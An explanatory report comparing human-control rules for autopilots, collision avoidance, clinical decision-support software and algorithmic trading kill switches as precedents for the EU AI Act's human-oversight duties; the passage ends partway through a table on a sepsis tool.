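# Human control requirements in aviation, medicine and algorithmic trading as precedents for AI oversight law

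## What the law means by human control of a machine

Human oversight is a person's legal duty and practical ability to watch an automated system, understand it, correct it and stop it. Aviation, medicine and algorithmic trading (the buying and selling of securities by computer program) all have detailed oversight rules, which different regulators wrote at different times. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation covering many sectors, applies a general version of the duty to "high-risk" systems, including those for hiring, credit scoring and medicine. Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa have similar but less specific requirements, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025). Lawmakers can learn from experience with the older rules in aviation, medicine and trading, but those rules do not all use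 "control" in the same sense, and the differences appear in ordinary work.

When air traffic control gives an airliner on approach a late change of heading, the captain may decide that turning by hand is quicker than reprogramming the autopilot. The captain presses a button on the control wheel to disconnect the autopilot, a light and a sound confirm it, and the captain flies the turn. US design rules cover most of this sequence. *Flight guidance system*, a section of the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), requires manufacturers to fit a quick disconnect on both control wheels, within easy reach of each pilot. The disconnection warning must be distinct from every other cockpit warning. If a pilot pushes hard against the controls without first disconnecting the autopilot, the autopilot must not create a hazard.

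In a clinic, a program reads a patient's record and recommends a blood thinner, but only the doctor can prescribe it. The doctor checks the program's reasons, sees that they omit a recent bleed, and prescribes something else. In 2016 the US Congress excluded certain decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the exclusion. According to *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software*, by the law firm Haynes Boone, one criterion is that the software must let the professional "independently review the basis" of a recommendation, so that the professional is not meant to rely primarily on it. Some programs are therefore exempt from device regulation partly because a doctor can reject their recommendations.

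The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known in the industry as RTS 6, requires algorithmic trading firms to have "kill functionality", the power to cancel all their unexecuted orders. If an algorithm starts sending the same order repeatedly, for example, an alert reaches the trader in charge and the firm can use this power to stop those orders from being executed. In its answer on *Kill functionality* (2017), the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) accepts a mix of switches and procedures, as long as a single decision can withdraw all the firm's orders, or any subset of them, at once. The firm must also know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order so that it can cancel selectively.

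The captain, the doctor and the trading firm all controlled a machine, in the everyday sense, but they did different things.

One form of human control is *approving each action*, as when the doctor's software could do nothing until the doctor approved it. The World Health Organization has this form in mind in its principle that humans should make the final decision in medicine. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) contrasts this principle with how clinicians actually use such tools. Another form is *watching* the system, which RTS 6 assigns to both the trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk control function that does not report to that trader. RTS 6 also requires alerts within five seconds of the event. In a cockpit, pilots depend on the display to watch the system, so manufacturers must show them which mode it is in, and the position of a selector switch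 does not count.

*Overriding* means replacing the system's output or command with one's own, as the doctor did with a different prescription. *Stopping* means halting the system without replacing its output, as a firm does when it cancels its orders without deciding what to trade instead. The captain's button does a bit of both, because whoever disconnects the autopilot has to start flying the plane.

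Human control can also mean *answering for the result*, which requires no action when something goes wrong. Under the eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, one person is directly responsible for the flight and has final authority over it. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot in command may break the operating rules as far as the emergency demands, and must explain the breach in writing if the regulator asks. Trading firms carry a similar responsibility collectively. Under RTS 6, they remain fully responsible even for software they bought from someone else.

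A person can have some of these five powers and duties without the others, and much of the argument over oversight law is about what happens in those cases. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight by two activities, monitoring and intervening, and adds that intervening takes both the understanding to see that something is wrong and the power to change it. The paper warns of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. RTS 6 partly addresses this problem for bought-in software by requiring the firm to hold enough knowledge and documentation to meet its duties. A statute that promises "human control" without saying which of the five it means allows a person to be held responsible for harm they have no power to stop.

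### In the loop and on the loop

Writers on AI usually distinguish a person *in the loop*, who must approve each action, from a person *on the loop*, who watches a system act by itself and can intervene. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace these phrases to three fields: aviation, where the human is there to prevent harm; autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions; and machine learning, where people's responses help to train the model. A computer scientist and a lawyer can therefore agree that a human should be "in the loop" and mean quite different things.

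Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a cleaner test based on what happens if the human does nothing. The human is in the loop if the system then produces no decision, and on the loop if it carries on. An older scale of automation levels doesn't mark this distinction. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, while at level six the human has a limited time to veto before the computer goes ahead. That looks like one small step up in autonomy, but it changes whether the computer acts when the human doesn't respond.

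Under this test, a person whose signature is required is in the loop, even if they sign carelessly. The same person can also be on the loop. A radiologist who must sign each report is in the loop for that report, and she is on the loop for the software if the hospital expects her to notice it getting worse over the months.

Human control also differs by when it is exercised. Baum and Laux distinguish between a person who can step in before a decision takes effect, one who reviews logs later and changes how the system behaves next time, and one who sets the limits in advance. Their example of the last is emergency braking in a car, which happens too fast for anyone to correct, although a person may be able to adjust its sensitivity beforehand. Pre-trade controls, the automatic checks on an order before it reaches the market, work the same way. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*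 (2026) adds the term *over the loop* for people who set objectives and review aggregate performance. A trading firm can therefore exercise a fair amount of human control over an order that no human saw, provided somebody chose the limits with care and keeps revising them.

### Why the person in charge may not be in control

A person in a position to intervene may still fail to do so because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when available evidence shows that it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes people overlooking a problem because the system did not flag it, and acting on advice they had reason to doubt. Someone on the loop is more prone to the first error, and someone in the loop to the second. The report links the bias to mental shortcuts and to a belief that the machine's judgement is better than one's own. *What Does It Mean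 for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* identifies time pressure, a demanding task and a system that seems authoritative as the conditions that make the bias most dangerous, and a busy hospital is likely to have all three.

If a system is right 99 times in 100, checking it only lightly may be sensible. The bias is continuing to rely on it despite evidence that it is wrong.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a harder problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, which tend to be the regular ones, and leave the human operator the rare cases that nobody foresaw or could specify. Handling such a case takes skill and an up-to-date understanding of what the process is doing. People get both from doing the job, so operators lose both when the machine does it instead. They spend the day monitoring, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*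 (2026) notes people are demonstrably poor at sustaining. *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities* (2025) picks out another oddity in Bainbridge's argument, that an organisation installs the machine because it performs better than people and then appoints a person to check that it is performing well.

Loss of skill through disuse needs different remedies from automation bias, because an operator immune to that bias would still be out of practice. More reliable machines may make the problem worse, since operators get less practice at handling failures. *Ironies of Generative AI* (2024) describes traders who moved from executing trades to monitoring them. They could not keep up in real time, so they fell back on a more abstract view of the market and missed more trades while they interpreted it. Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to newcomers who learn a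 task with AI from the start and may never acquire the skill an overseer would need.

However, Bainbridge's argument applies only when the machine takes over the work and the person just supervises. A doctor who reads every scan before looking at the software's answer keeps practising, and so does a pilot who regularly flies by hand. How much skill people lose, and how fast they lose it, are empirical questions.

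### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act splits the oversight duty between two parties. The *provider* develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name; the *deployer* uses it under its authority. A software company that sells a tool for ranking job applicants is a provider, and the employer that uses the tool is a deployer. Article 14 is addressed mainly to providers. They must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use, with measures in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. They can build those measures into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Article 14(4) then lists what the overseers must be in a position to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

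- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies and malfunctions;
- "remain aware" of the possible tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Act itself names as automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces;
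- intervene, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure, so that it comes to a halt "in a safe state", meaning a condition in which the stopped system does no further harm.

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reads this as enough to understand how the system functions and to take appropriate action. Authority is the easiest of the three to overlook, but a junior clerk who sees that a ranking is absurd may lack the power to reject it.

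Article 14(4) covers three of the five meanings of control, namely watching, overriding and stopping. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) observes that the Article requires a human to be able to override the system, which is different from requiring a human to be present. Baum and Laux accordingly treat the statutory duty as a demanding form of on-the-loop control, in which the overseer must be ready to intervene as well as formally able to. Approval of each action is required only for certain biometric identification systems, where a deployer may not act on a match until two competent people have separately verified it, with exceptions for policing and border control. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26(2) makes the overseer answerable for the result in the way that US law makes the pilot in command answerable for a flight.

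The explicit mention of automation bias is unusual. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe it to be the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they point out that the duty is one of awareness. The provider must enable overseers to know about the bias. Whether knowing about it helps them resist it is an empirical question, and the Act's text does not settle it. (The high-risk duties themselves will apply only from December 2027 and August 2028, after a postponement.)

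### When a rule in one field is a precedent for another

In this report, a "precedent" is a rule in one field that can provide evidence about how a similar rule might work in another. It is not binding in the way a court precedent is, so an autopilot rule does not bind companies that sell hiring software. People who evaluate public policy have thought carefully about when such inferences hold.

In *The Generalizability Puzzle*, in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Mary Ann Bates and Rachel Glennerster describe a 2013 request from the president of Rwanda for trial results that could guide policy. In one Kenyan trial, schools had shown pupils a ten-minute video and figures on HIV rates among older men, and over the following year the number of teenage girls who became pregnant by older men fell by more than 60 per cent. The programme seemed to work by telling girls something they did not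 know. But a quick survey in Rwanda found that most girls already knew older men were the riskier partners, and that they greatly overestimated infection rates among men of every age. Correct figures might have made unprotected sex look safer. Although the problem was similar and the Kenyan evidence was strong, the researchers advised against copying the programme because the mechanism behind it was missing in Rwanda.

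An oversight rule can serve as a precedent for a new field only if that field has a similar problem, the rule can work there in a similar way, and there is evidence that it had the intended effect where regulators first applied it.

Lawmakers who borrow from these precedents are most likely to go wrong when they copy the control mechanism, because a rule's wording is much easier to reproduce than the circumstances it depends on. The autopilot disconnect works because a trained pilot is at the controls of an aircraft that can still fly. The same button on a system that sorts ten thousand benefit claims overnight may stop the system as intended, but with nobody available who could process the claims.

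It is also hard to show that a rule works. Langer and colleagues distinguish checklists, which can confirm that a stop button exists and that the overseer has been trained, from experiments, which can show whether overseers notice errors and correct them. Much of the evidence offered as proof that a rule works is of the checklist kind. Outcomes can also mislead, because if accidents fall after a new rule, better engines or weather forecasts may have caused part of the decline.

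Fields do not have to be alike for one to inform another. Bates and Glennerster also report that evaluations from Kenya and India, where pupils had fallen years behind the curriculum, helped shape a successful tutoring programme in Chicago, where some pupils had the same problem. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) similarly treats clinical research and civil aviation as imperfect but useful models for AI. It cautions that AI capabilities change quickly and that people agree less about what an AI evaluation should measure than about a clinical endpoint or an airworthiness standard.

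Aviation, medicine and algorithmic trading are useful to compare because they differ in ways that ought to matter. A pilot may have seconds or minutes to act and a doctor often has hours, while an algorithm can send a great many orders before anyone can read an alert. Pilots share their passengers' danger, doctors do not share their patients', and a trading error can hurt the firm, its counterparties and investors with no connection to it. The duty falls on one named person in the cockpit, on a profession in the clinic and on a firm in the market. A form of control that works in all three fields probably does not depend on the peculiarities of any one of them. If it works in only one, it helps to identify which local condition it depends on and whether the AI system in question meets that condition.

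## The case for final human authority, from pilots and autopilots

Aviation law gives one person on board, the pilot in command, final authority over a flight. The US rule is section 91.3 of the aviation regulations. Its worldwide counterpart is in Annex 2 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty under which the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets standards. Both let the pilot in command break other rules in an emergency. Annex 2 also makes that pilot responsible for following the rules even while a colleague is flying.

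The best argument for this rule comes from emergencies that nobody planned for. In January 2009 an Airbus A320 hit a flock of geese just after leaving New York's LaGuardia airport and lost thrust in both engines. The controller offered runways at two airports. Captain Chesley Sullenberger judged that he could reach neither, so he and First Officer Jeffrey Skiles landed on the Hudson River. No one died (Fortune, *Airlines pushing one pilot in cockpit passenger jets instead of two*, 2022). The crew's checklist for losing both engines was written for a much higher altitude and much more time. The controller could not tell from a radar screen how far the aeroplane would glide, and Sullenberger had no time to explain.

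A single commander also settles disagreements quickly, because everyone on board knows whose choice stands. Without the power to break rules, a captain might follow an instruction into a thunderstorm for fear of a penalty. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a North American pilots' union, argues more broadly that pilots "remain the ultimate force for safety in the skies" even as technology advances.

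### What the captain's authority depends on

A pilot's final authority is of little use if the aeroplane does not respond to the pilot. Section 25.1329, the US rule that requires the autopilot's quick disconnect and its distinctive warning, also allows disconnection to disturb the flight path only slightly in normal conditions, so that the pilot takes over an aircraft that is still flying steadily. Pilots must also be able to move the thrust levers by hand, without excessive force, while an automatic system is setting the engine power.

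Other automation moves control surfaces in the background to keep the aircraft stable. Under Section 25.672, the design of such a system must let pilots initially counter a failure "without requiring exceptional pilot skill or strength". They might switch the system off or move the controls in the normal sense, pulling back to raise the nose. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, quotes this rule in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Alerts must also be easy to notice and understand, even when several go off together. These rules depend on predictions about how pilots will react. The NTSB was concerned that crews in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes had not reacted as Boeing's safety assessment assumed.

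Section 25.1302 addresses crew mistakes by requiring cockpit equipment to behave predictably and let the crew intervene in a way that suits the task. As far as practicable, the equipment must also help the crew manage errors that can reasonably be expected in service. The rule does not cover poor manual flying or reckless or malicious acts. If a captain selects the wrong mode on a confusing panel, the mistake is partly the manufacturer's problem, but the captain keeps full authority.

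All of these are conditions of certification, in which a regulator approves a design before use, based on evidence that it meets set requirements. Pilots also need approval to command a large aircraft or a jet, in the form of a type rating, a qualification for one particular model. Airlines regularly test their pilots in simulators on failures they may never meet in service.

The captain makes the final decision, but normally after hearing from a second pilot who is competent to disagree. In Europe, airlines must have two pilots on any turbojet and on any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats, according to Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*. US airlines also have a two-pilot minimum, which ALPA's *Maintain Pilot Staffing Levels* urges the government to keep. Rutten and colleagues call the pilots' checking of each other's actions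 and decisions a cornerstone of multi-crew flying.

### Controls that refuse and controls that resist

A pilot's right to override the autopilot does not settle what should happen when the pilot's own command is dangerous. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers translate the pilot's control inputs into movements of the control surfaces, so the manufacturer can program limits on how the aircraft responds. These limits are called flight-envelope protection, and Airbus and Boeing have built them differently.

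In an Airbus working normally, the pilot cannot bank beyond 67 degrees, pull more than 2.5g (two and a half times the force of gravity), or raise the wing's *angle of attack*, its angle to the oncoming air, far enough to stall it. Pulling the sidestick fully back gives as much lift as these limits allow. In a Boeing 777, once the bank passes about 35 degrees, the control wheel pushes back, but a pilot who pushes hard enough can bank further.

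Airbus's approach suits a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead, because the pilot can pull as hard as possible without judging how hard is too hard. Boeing's approach lets the pilot exceed the designer's limit when that limit is wrong. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747, an older type without such computers, fell about 30,000 feet out of control over the Pacific. The crew pulled out at around 5g, twice what an Airbus would normally permit, and landed the damaged aircraft at San Francisco. But an aircraft with firm limits might never have rolled into the dive.

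Accident records cannot easily settle the argument, because they do not include the stalls that the limits prevented. Airbus's protections also depend on sensors, and some stop working when those sensors fail, as happened on Air France 447 in 2009. Pilots may therefore have to fly without even Airbus's firm limits when the aircraft is already in trouble.

### Why pilots follow the collision-avoidance system

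Airliners carry a system, TCAS, that exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and works out whether their paths will bring them too close. At high altitude it issues a warning about 48 seconds before the closest approach and a *resolution advisory*, an instruction to climb or descend, at 35 seconds. The units in the two aircraft coordinate, so that if one crew gets "climb" the other gets "descend". Pilots carry out the manoeuvre themselves.

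On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev and a DHL Boeing 757 were on crossing courses at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. A Swiss controller noticed late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's collision-avoidance system advised its crew to climb, and the Boeing's advised its crew to descend. A copilot on the Tupolev pointed out that the advisory was to climb, but the commander replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller repeated his instruction, then told them that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was coming from the left. The Boeing's crew followed their own advisory, so both aircraft descended. They collided 36 seconds after the advisories, killing all 71 people on board. This account comes from the US Federal Aviation Administration's history of the accident, *Tupolev TU154M and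 Boeing 757-200*.

The controller was badly placed to give the deciding instruction. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation agency BFU, describes him working alone at two workstations with different radio frequencies while a colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled his visual conflict alert and his main telephone lines. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried to call him, but could not get through. TCAS did not send its advisories to the ground, and the controller missed the Boeing crew's radio message that they were descending.

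None of this removed the Tupolev commander's authority to reject the controller's instruction. He used that authority to trust a person over a machine, as his training had taught him. The aircraft's manual described air traffic control as the most important tool for avoiding collisions and TCAS as an addition, while DHL had trained its crews to put TCAS first. The FAA reports that both crews followed their training and that the combination was fatal. It was also unclear who was pilot in command, because the airline's papers named the commander but the national authority's rules gave the role to the instructor beside him. The copilot who questioned the descent had no assigned duties on the flight.

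One argument for putting TCAS first is that the two aircraft must coordinate. A commander deciding alone may have sensible reasons to trust the controller, but a descent that looks safe from one cockpit can cancel the other aircraft's avoiding action. Pilots also have no time to discuss an advisory, because they are supposed to reach a climb or descent of 1,500 feet per minute within five seconds. And an advisory appears only when the ordinary means of keeping aircraft apart are failing, so the controller's picture of the traffic is then less reliable than usual.

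A similar conflict had nearly caused a larger disaster in Japan 17 months earlier. A controller confused two flights and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. Its crew kept descending despite a "climb" advisory, while the other aircraft descended as its own system advised. A last-second dive avoided a collision but seriously injured nine of the more than 400 people on the 747.

ICAO adopted stronger rules in March 2003, and they applied from that November. The current European wording, which the UK has kept, appears in the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*. Pilots must follow an advisory immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would jeopardise the safety of the aircraft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) reminded crews in its bulletin *SIB 2013-11R1* (2013) that this duty applies in clear weather too, because some manuals could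 lead them to think that they might disregard an advisory if they could see the other aircraft.

The pilot in command still has final authority, but within narrower limits. Another provision, the UK CAA's *SERA.3201 General*, preserves the pilot's responsibility to take whatever action will best avert a collision. Pilots accepted this arrangement willingly. In 1992, a decade before the Überlingen collision, ALPA's representative told a congressional hearing that the union wanted a last-resort system that pilots trusted completely and would respond to "in a mandatory sense".

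### When the protection itself was wrong

Unlike at Überlingen, where a person overruled a machine that was right, the machine was wrong on Qantas Flight 72 in October 2008, and for about two seconds the captain could not correct it. The Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet on its way to Perth when one of its three air-data units began to send false readings. The autopilot disconnected and the captain flew by hand. Two minutes later the nose dropped abruptly. He pulled back on the sidestick at once, but the aircraft did not at first respond, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) report *In-flight upset, 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2011).

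The fault came from a gap in how the flight-control computers filtered data. They compared three measurements of the angle of attack and normally used the average of the first two. If one of those two strayed too far from the others, the computers held the last good value for 1.2 seconds, then accepted the next readings as valid. A second false spike that arrived exactly at the end of the 1.2 seconds could get through. In Airbus's reconstruction, a false reading of 50.6 degrees averaged with a true one of 2.3 gave about 26 degrees, far above the stall threshold. The stall protection moved the elevators, the surfaces on the tail that raise or lower the nose, 4 degrees to push the nose down. A second correction, meant to stop the nose from rising at high speed, added another 6 degrees.

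At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, many because they were not wearing seat belts and hit the ceiling. A second, milder dive followed less than three minutes later, and this time the sidestick had no effect for about 2.8 seconds.

Disconnecting the autopilot could not help because it was already off. Envelope protection is part of the basic flight controls and keeps working when the pilot flies by hand. A law that guarantees a way to switch off one automatic function may therefore leave a more basic one in control. Still, letting pilots override the controls by force might not have prevented much of the harm to passengers, because the nose-down command lasted less than two seconds and people without belts were probably out of their seats before any pilot could have reversed the movement.

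The design had also met its safety target. The ATSB found no other case of the flaw affecting an aircraft's path in more than 28 million flight hours. One event in that time is a little over a third of the rate certifiers commonly use as the limit for a "hazardous" failure, which is one in ten million hours, although a single event gives only a rough estimate of the rate. The protections could not have caused the same dive close to the ground, because the stall protection needed a longer confirmation there and the other correction was not available at low speed. Airbus later redesigned the filtering and gave crews a procedure for the same sensor failure.

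The captain could deal with everything after the dives. False stall and overspeed warnings kept sounding, and the fault messages scrolled too fast for the crew to work through. He stopped relying on his own display, flew by the standby instruments and diverted to Learmonth, where he landed safely about 50 minutes after the first dive.

TCAS and envelope protection both take precedence over a pilot's judgement. TCAS issues an instruction, which a pilot who knows it to be dangerous can still refuse. Envelope protection acts on the controls directly, and the pilot's refusal has no effect while the protection is active. Safety then depends much more on the quality of the sensors and the certification, since no one in the cockpit can make up for an error in time.

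### One pilot at the controls

Qantas 72 had three pilots. The first officer had gone on a break about three minutes before the first dive, and the second officer, who had taken his seat, was on the interphone asking him to come back. Aircraft manufacturers want approval for extended minimum crew operations (eMCO), in which one pilot would be alone in the cockpit during the cruise on long flights while the other sleeps. Both pilots would be present for take-off and landing. A more distant proposal would have only one pilot for the whole flight.

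Travel Tomorrow reports that Airbus and Dassault applied to EASA between 2019 and 2022, and that Airbus argued new cockpit technology would let crews organise their time better during the cruise. The case has some merit. European rules already let one pilot nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes while the other flies, and a pilot is alone at the controls whenever the other goes to the toilet. The autopilot does most of the flying in cruise, and a planned rest away from the controls might leave both pilots fresher for landing. AviTrader reported the view that aircraft such as the Airbus A350 would suit solo cruising because they exceed the minimum safety standards for certification.

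EASA required solo cruising to provide an "equivalent or higher level of safety" and commissioned Dutch and German aerospace institutes to study whether it could. Rutten and colleagues combined literature reviews, interviews, a pilot survey and two sets of simulator experiments. They concluded in June 2025 that nobody could currently demonstrate equivalent safety.

One problem is noticing when the lone pilot is unwell. In an older simulation, a fellow pilot took 90 seconds on average to detect subtle incapacitation. The institutes found no single instrument that could measure every form of incapacitation, and thought cabin crew visits would probably come too late. Fatigue makes the problem more pressing. In one of the experiments, 80 per cent of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep.

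Waking the other pilot does not immediately restore a two-person crew. People can think poorly for up to 35 minutes after waking, and they tend to overestimate how well they have recovered. If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. A sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand what was happening and put on a mask in that time. The lone pilot would also have to stay strapped in for up to two and a half hours at a time, while healthy pilots use the toilet about every two hours.

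The loss of cross-checking is most directly relevant to final authority. In one experiment, a pilot dealing with a medical emergency chose an unsuitable diversion airport. The crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together. The institutes could not identify any technical or procedural substitute for that kind of check. Software can verify a predictable step, such as a switch setting, more easily than a judgement about where to land.

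A captain who has just woken may have legal authority as pilot in command but be unfit to make decisions. Pilots in the experiments thought it unrealistic to expect a captain to stay out of an emergency for a fixed recovery period after waking.

The study does not show that solo cruising is unsafe. Manufacturers had not supplied details of the new systems, so the institutes could not judge how well they would work, and the experiments involved few crews. Some results were reassuring. Crews handled an engine fire as well after a solo period as without one, although the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire began. But those who want to remove a safeguard with a long record should have to show that removing it is safe, and on this evidence they have not.

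Pilots' unions object to leaving one pilot alone in the cockpit. ALPA and its European and international counterparts called it "a profit-driven scheme" in a joint statement, reported in FLYING's *Single Pilot Ops 'A Profit-Driven Scheme,' Pilot Unions Say*. The International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) told ICAO in 2022 that nothing had proved safer than having a second rested, qualified pilot physically present. Unions have jobs to protect, but they also have support from elsewhere. The air traffic controllers' federation, IFATCA, joined IFALPA and the transport workers' federation, ITF, in presenting *Extended Minimum Crew Operations* to ICAO's assembly. In *Aeromedical Concerns with Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, the aviation doctors Simons, Maher and colleagues (2025) treat the two-pilot cockpit as a main safeguard. The change may not save airlines much money,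 however. Rutten and colleagues expected little saving unless regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours, and they found no sign that regulators would.

EASA had already moved its decision on reduced-crew operations from 2027 to 2030 before the study came out (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). It then paused the work. According to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025), the agency's new priority is a "smart cockpit" with better ways to reduce a pilot's workload, which would have to come before any proposal for solo flying. On that timetable, the two-pilot rule still stands in late 2026. ALPA has kept up its campaign against any change (*RCO Update*, 2025), while the European Cockpit Association regards the idea as stalled for now, FLYER reports.

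## The case for professional judgement, from clinicians and medical software

Most medical decisions allow more time than an in-flight emergency, and the right answer depends more on the individual patient. A pilot can follow a collision-avoidance advisory without knowing anything about the passengers, but a doctor choosing a blood thinner needs to know whether the patient often falls, or would accept a higher risk of stroke to lower the risk of bleeding. Some of this information is missing from the record the software uses, and the doctor learns it only by asking.

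The main argument for leaving the decision to a licensed professional is that software can apply evidence from thousands of patients, and the clinician can judge whether the patient in the room resembles them. If the software also shows its reasoning, the clinician can find a specific mistake, such as relying on an out-of-date kidney test, and still use the rest of the advice.

The argument also draws on US law, under which states license and can discipline doctors, nurses and pharmacists, while the FDA regulates products and mostly stays out of medical practice. A doctor may look up a guideline in a book that no regulator has approved. Software that finds the same guideline and matches it to the patient's record does a similar job faster, so it seems odd to make its developer seek the FDA's permission. Regulation might also make the software worse. According to National Law Review's *Ringing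 in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), critics including former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb feared that developers would leave out useful features to avoid the cost of device regulation.

All of this assumes that clinicians have the training and time to judge the software's reasons. US law makes both assumptions in its test for which software needs regulating.

### Four criteria for exemption

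*Software as a medical device* is software that has a medical purpose but is not part of a physical device, such as a program that examines skin photographs for signs of cancer. Regulators treat the software itself as a device. The FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2019) lists it alongside software *in* a medical device, such as the code that runs an insulin pump.

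Congress's 2016 exemption for decision-support software, part of the 21st Century Cures Act, covers a software function only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test on a sample such as blood, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
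3. It is intended to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them in deciding about an individual patient.

The first two criteria concern the software's input data. A single blood glucose result counts as medical information, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern, and software that analyses it remains a device. The FDA accepts that the two lie on a continuum. The third criterion excludes any software meant for patients, however well its output is explained. A program that tells a person with diabetes how much insulin to take is therefore a device.

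The fourth criterion puts the case for professional judgement into law. To meet it, the FDA recommends that developers identify the software's inputs and describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm and whose data they used. The output should also show any missing or unexpected patient data.

In one of the agency's examples, a program that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram fails the fourth criterion, even though its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and its label explains its purpose and intended users. It fails because the doctor cannot see which facts it took from the record or which of them influenced the suggestions. The doctor also lacks details, such as breast density or ethnicity, needed to judge whether the results apply to this patient. A program that gave the same suggestions but disclosed all this information could be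 exempt.

### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The criteria are set by statute, but developers depend on the FDA's non-binding guidance to interpret them. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted the exemption narrowly. Some lawyers objected that this guidance exceeded the agency's powers and in effect regulated clinical practice, according to *FDA relaxes oversight of general wellness devices*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The FDA replaced the guidance on 6 January 2026 without asking for public comment, and reissued the new version with a small correction on 29 January. Commissioner Marty Makary spoke of getting "out of the way" of tools that doctors find useful, but the changes were more modest, and commentators have described some of them inaccurately.

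The biggest change concerns single recommendations. In 2022, software failed the third criterion if it gave one specific diagnosis or treatment instead of a list of options, or if it gave a risk score for a particular disease. A single specific output still fails under the 2026 text, but if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA "intends to exercise enforcement discretion", meaning it will not enforce the device rules. A program may now recommend one particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The agency also dropped two programs from its list of regulated examples, one that picks a specific chemotherapy drug and one that identifies patients with possible opioid addiction.

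Developers reasonably complained that the old rule seemed to require them to add worse antibiotics to a list to win the exemption, even when one was clearly right. But the new policy does not explain how a developer should decide that only one option is appropriate, as Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). If the software has overlooked a diagnosis, it may present another as the only plausible one, and the doctor will have no alternative on the screen to compare it with. The FDA can still withdraw enforcement discretion if it sees a need, as Gonzalez and Newberger observe in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026).

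The rule on time-critical decisions barely changed. In 2022, software for urgent decisions failed the third criterion because the FDA thought it directed clinicians instead of advising them. It also failed the fourth because clinicians were unlikely to have time to review its reasons. In the version of 6 January 2026, the FDA removed all but one mention of urgency from its explanation of the third criterion and kept urgency under the fourth. The National Law Review article suggested that the remaining mention might be an oversight, and the FDA deleted it on 29 January as a "minor correction". Covington describes the limit as an addition to the fourth criterion, but it was already there in 2022. Urgent tools remain regulated because software must meet all four criteria to be exempt. The FDA has still not defined how urgent a decision must be to count.

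Commentators also disagree about how the FDA changed its discussion of *automation bias*. Gonzalez and Newberger write that the agency moved the discussion from the third criterion to the fourth. The definition is word for word the same, and the warning that urgency makes the bias worse moved with it, although RAPS reported that the agency had revised the definition and so removed a concern about over-reliance. The FDA did delete another warning, that a user is more likely to accept a single answer without considering other information. The deletion makes the guidance consistent with the new leniency towards single recommendations, but the FDA cited no evidence that the warning had been wrong.

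### A sepsis tool in two designs

Suppose a company makes an alarm and a planning tool for hospitals. The alarm scans the records of every patient on a ward and alerts a nurse when it detects probable sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A doctor who has admitted a stable adult with pneumonia opens the planning tool and sees a list of tests and treatments to consider, each with the guideline behind it. The list includes tests that could reveal sepsis early.

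| Criterion | Alarm | Planning tool |
|---|---|---|
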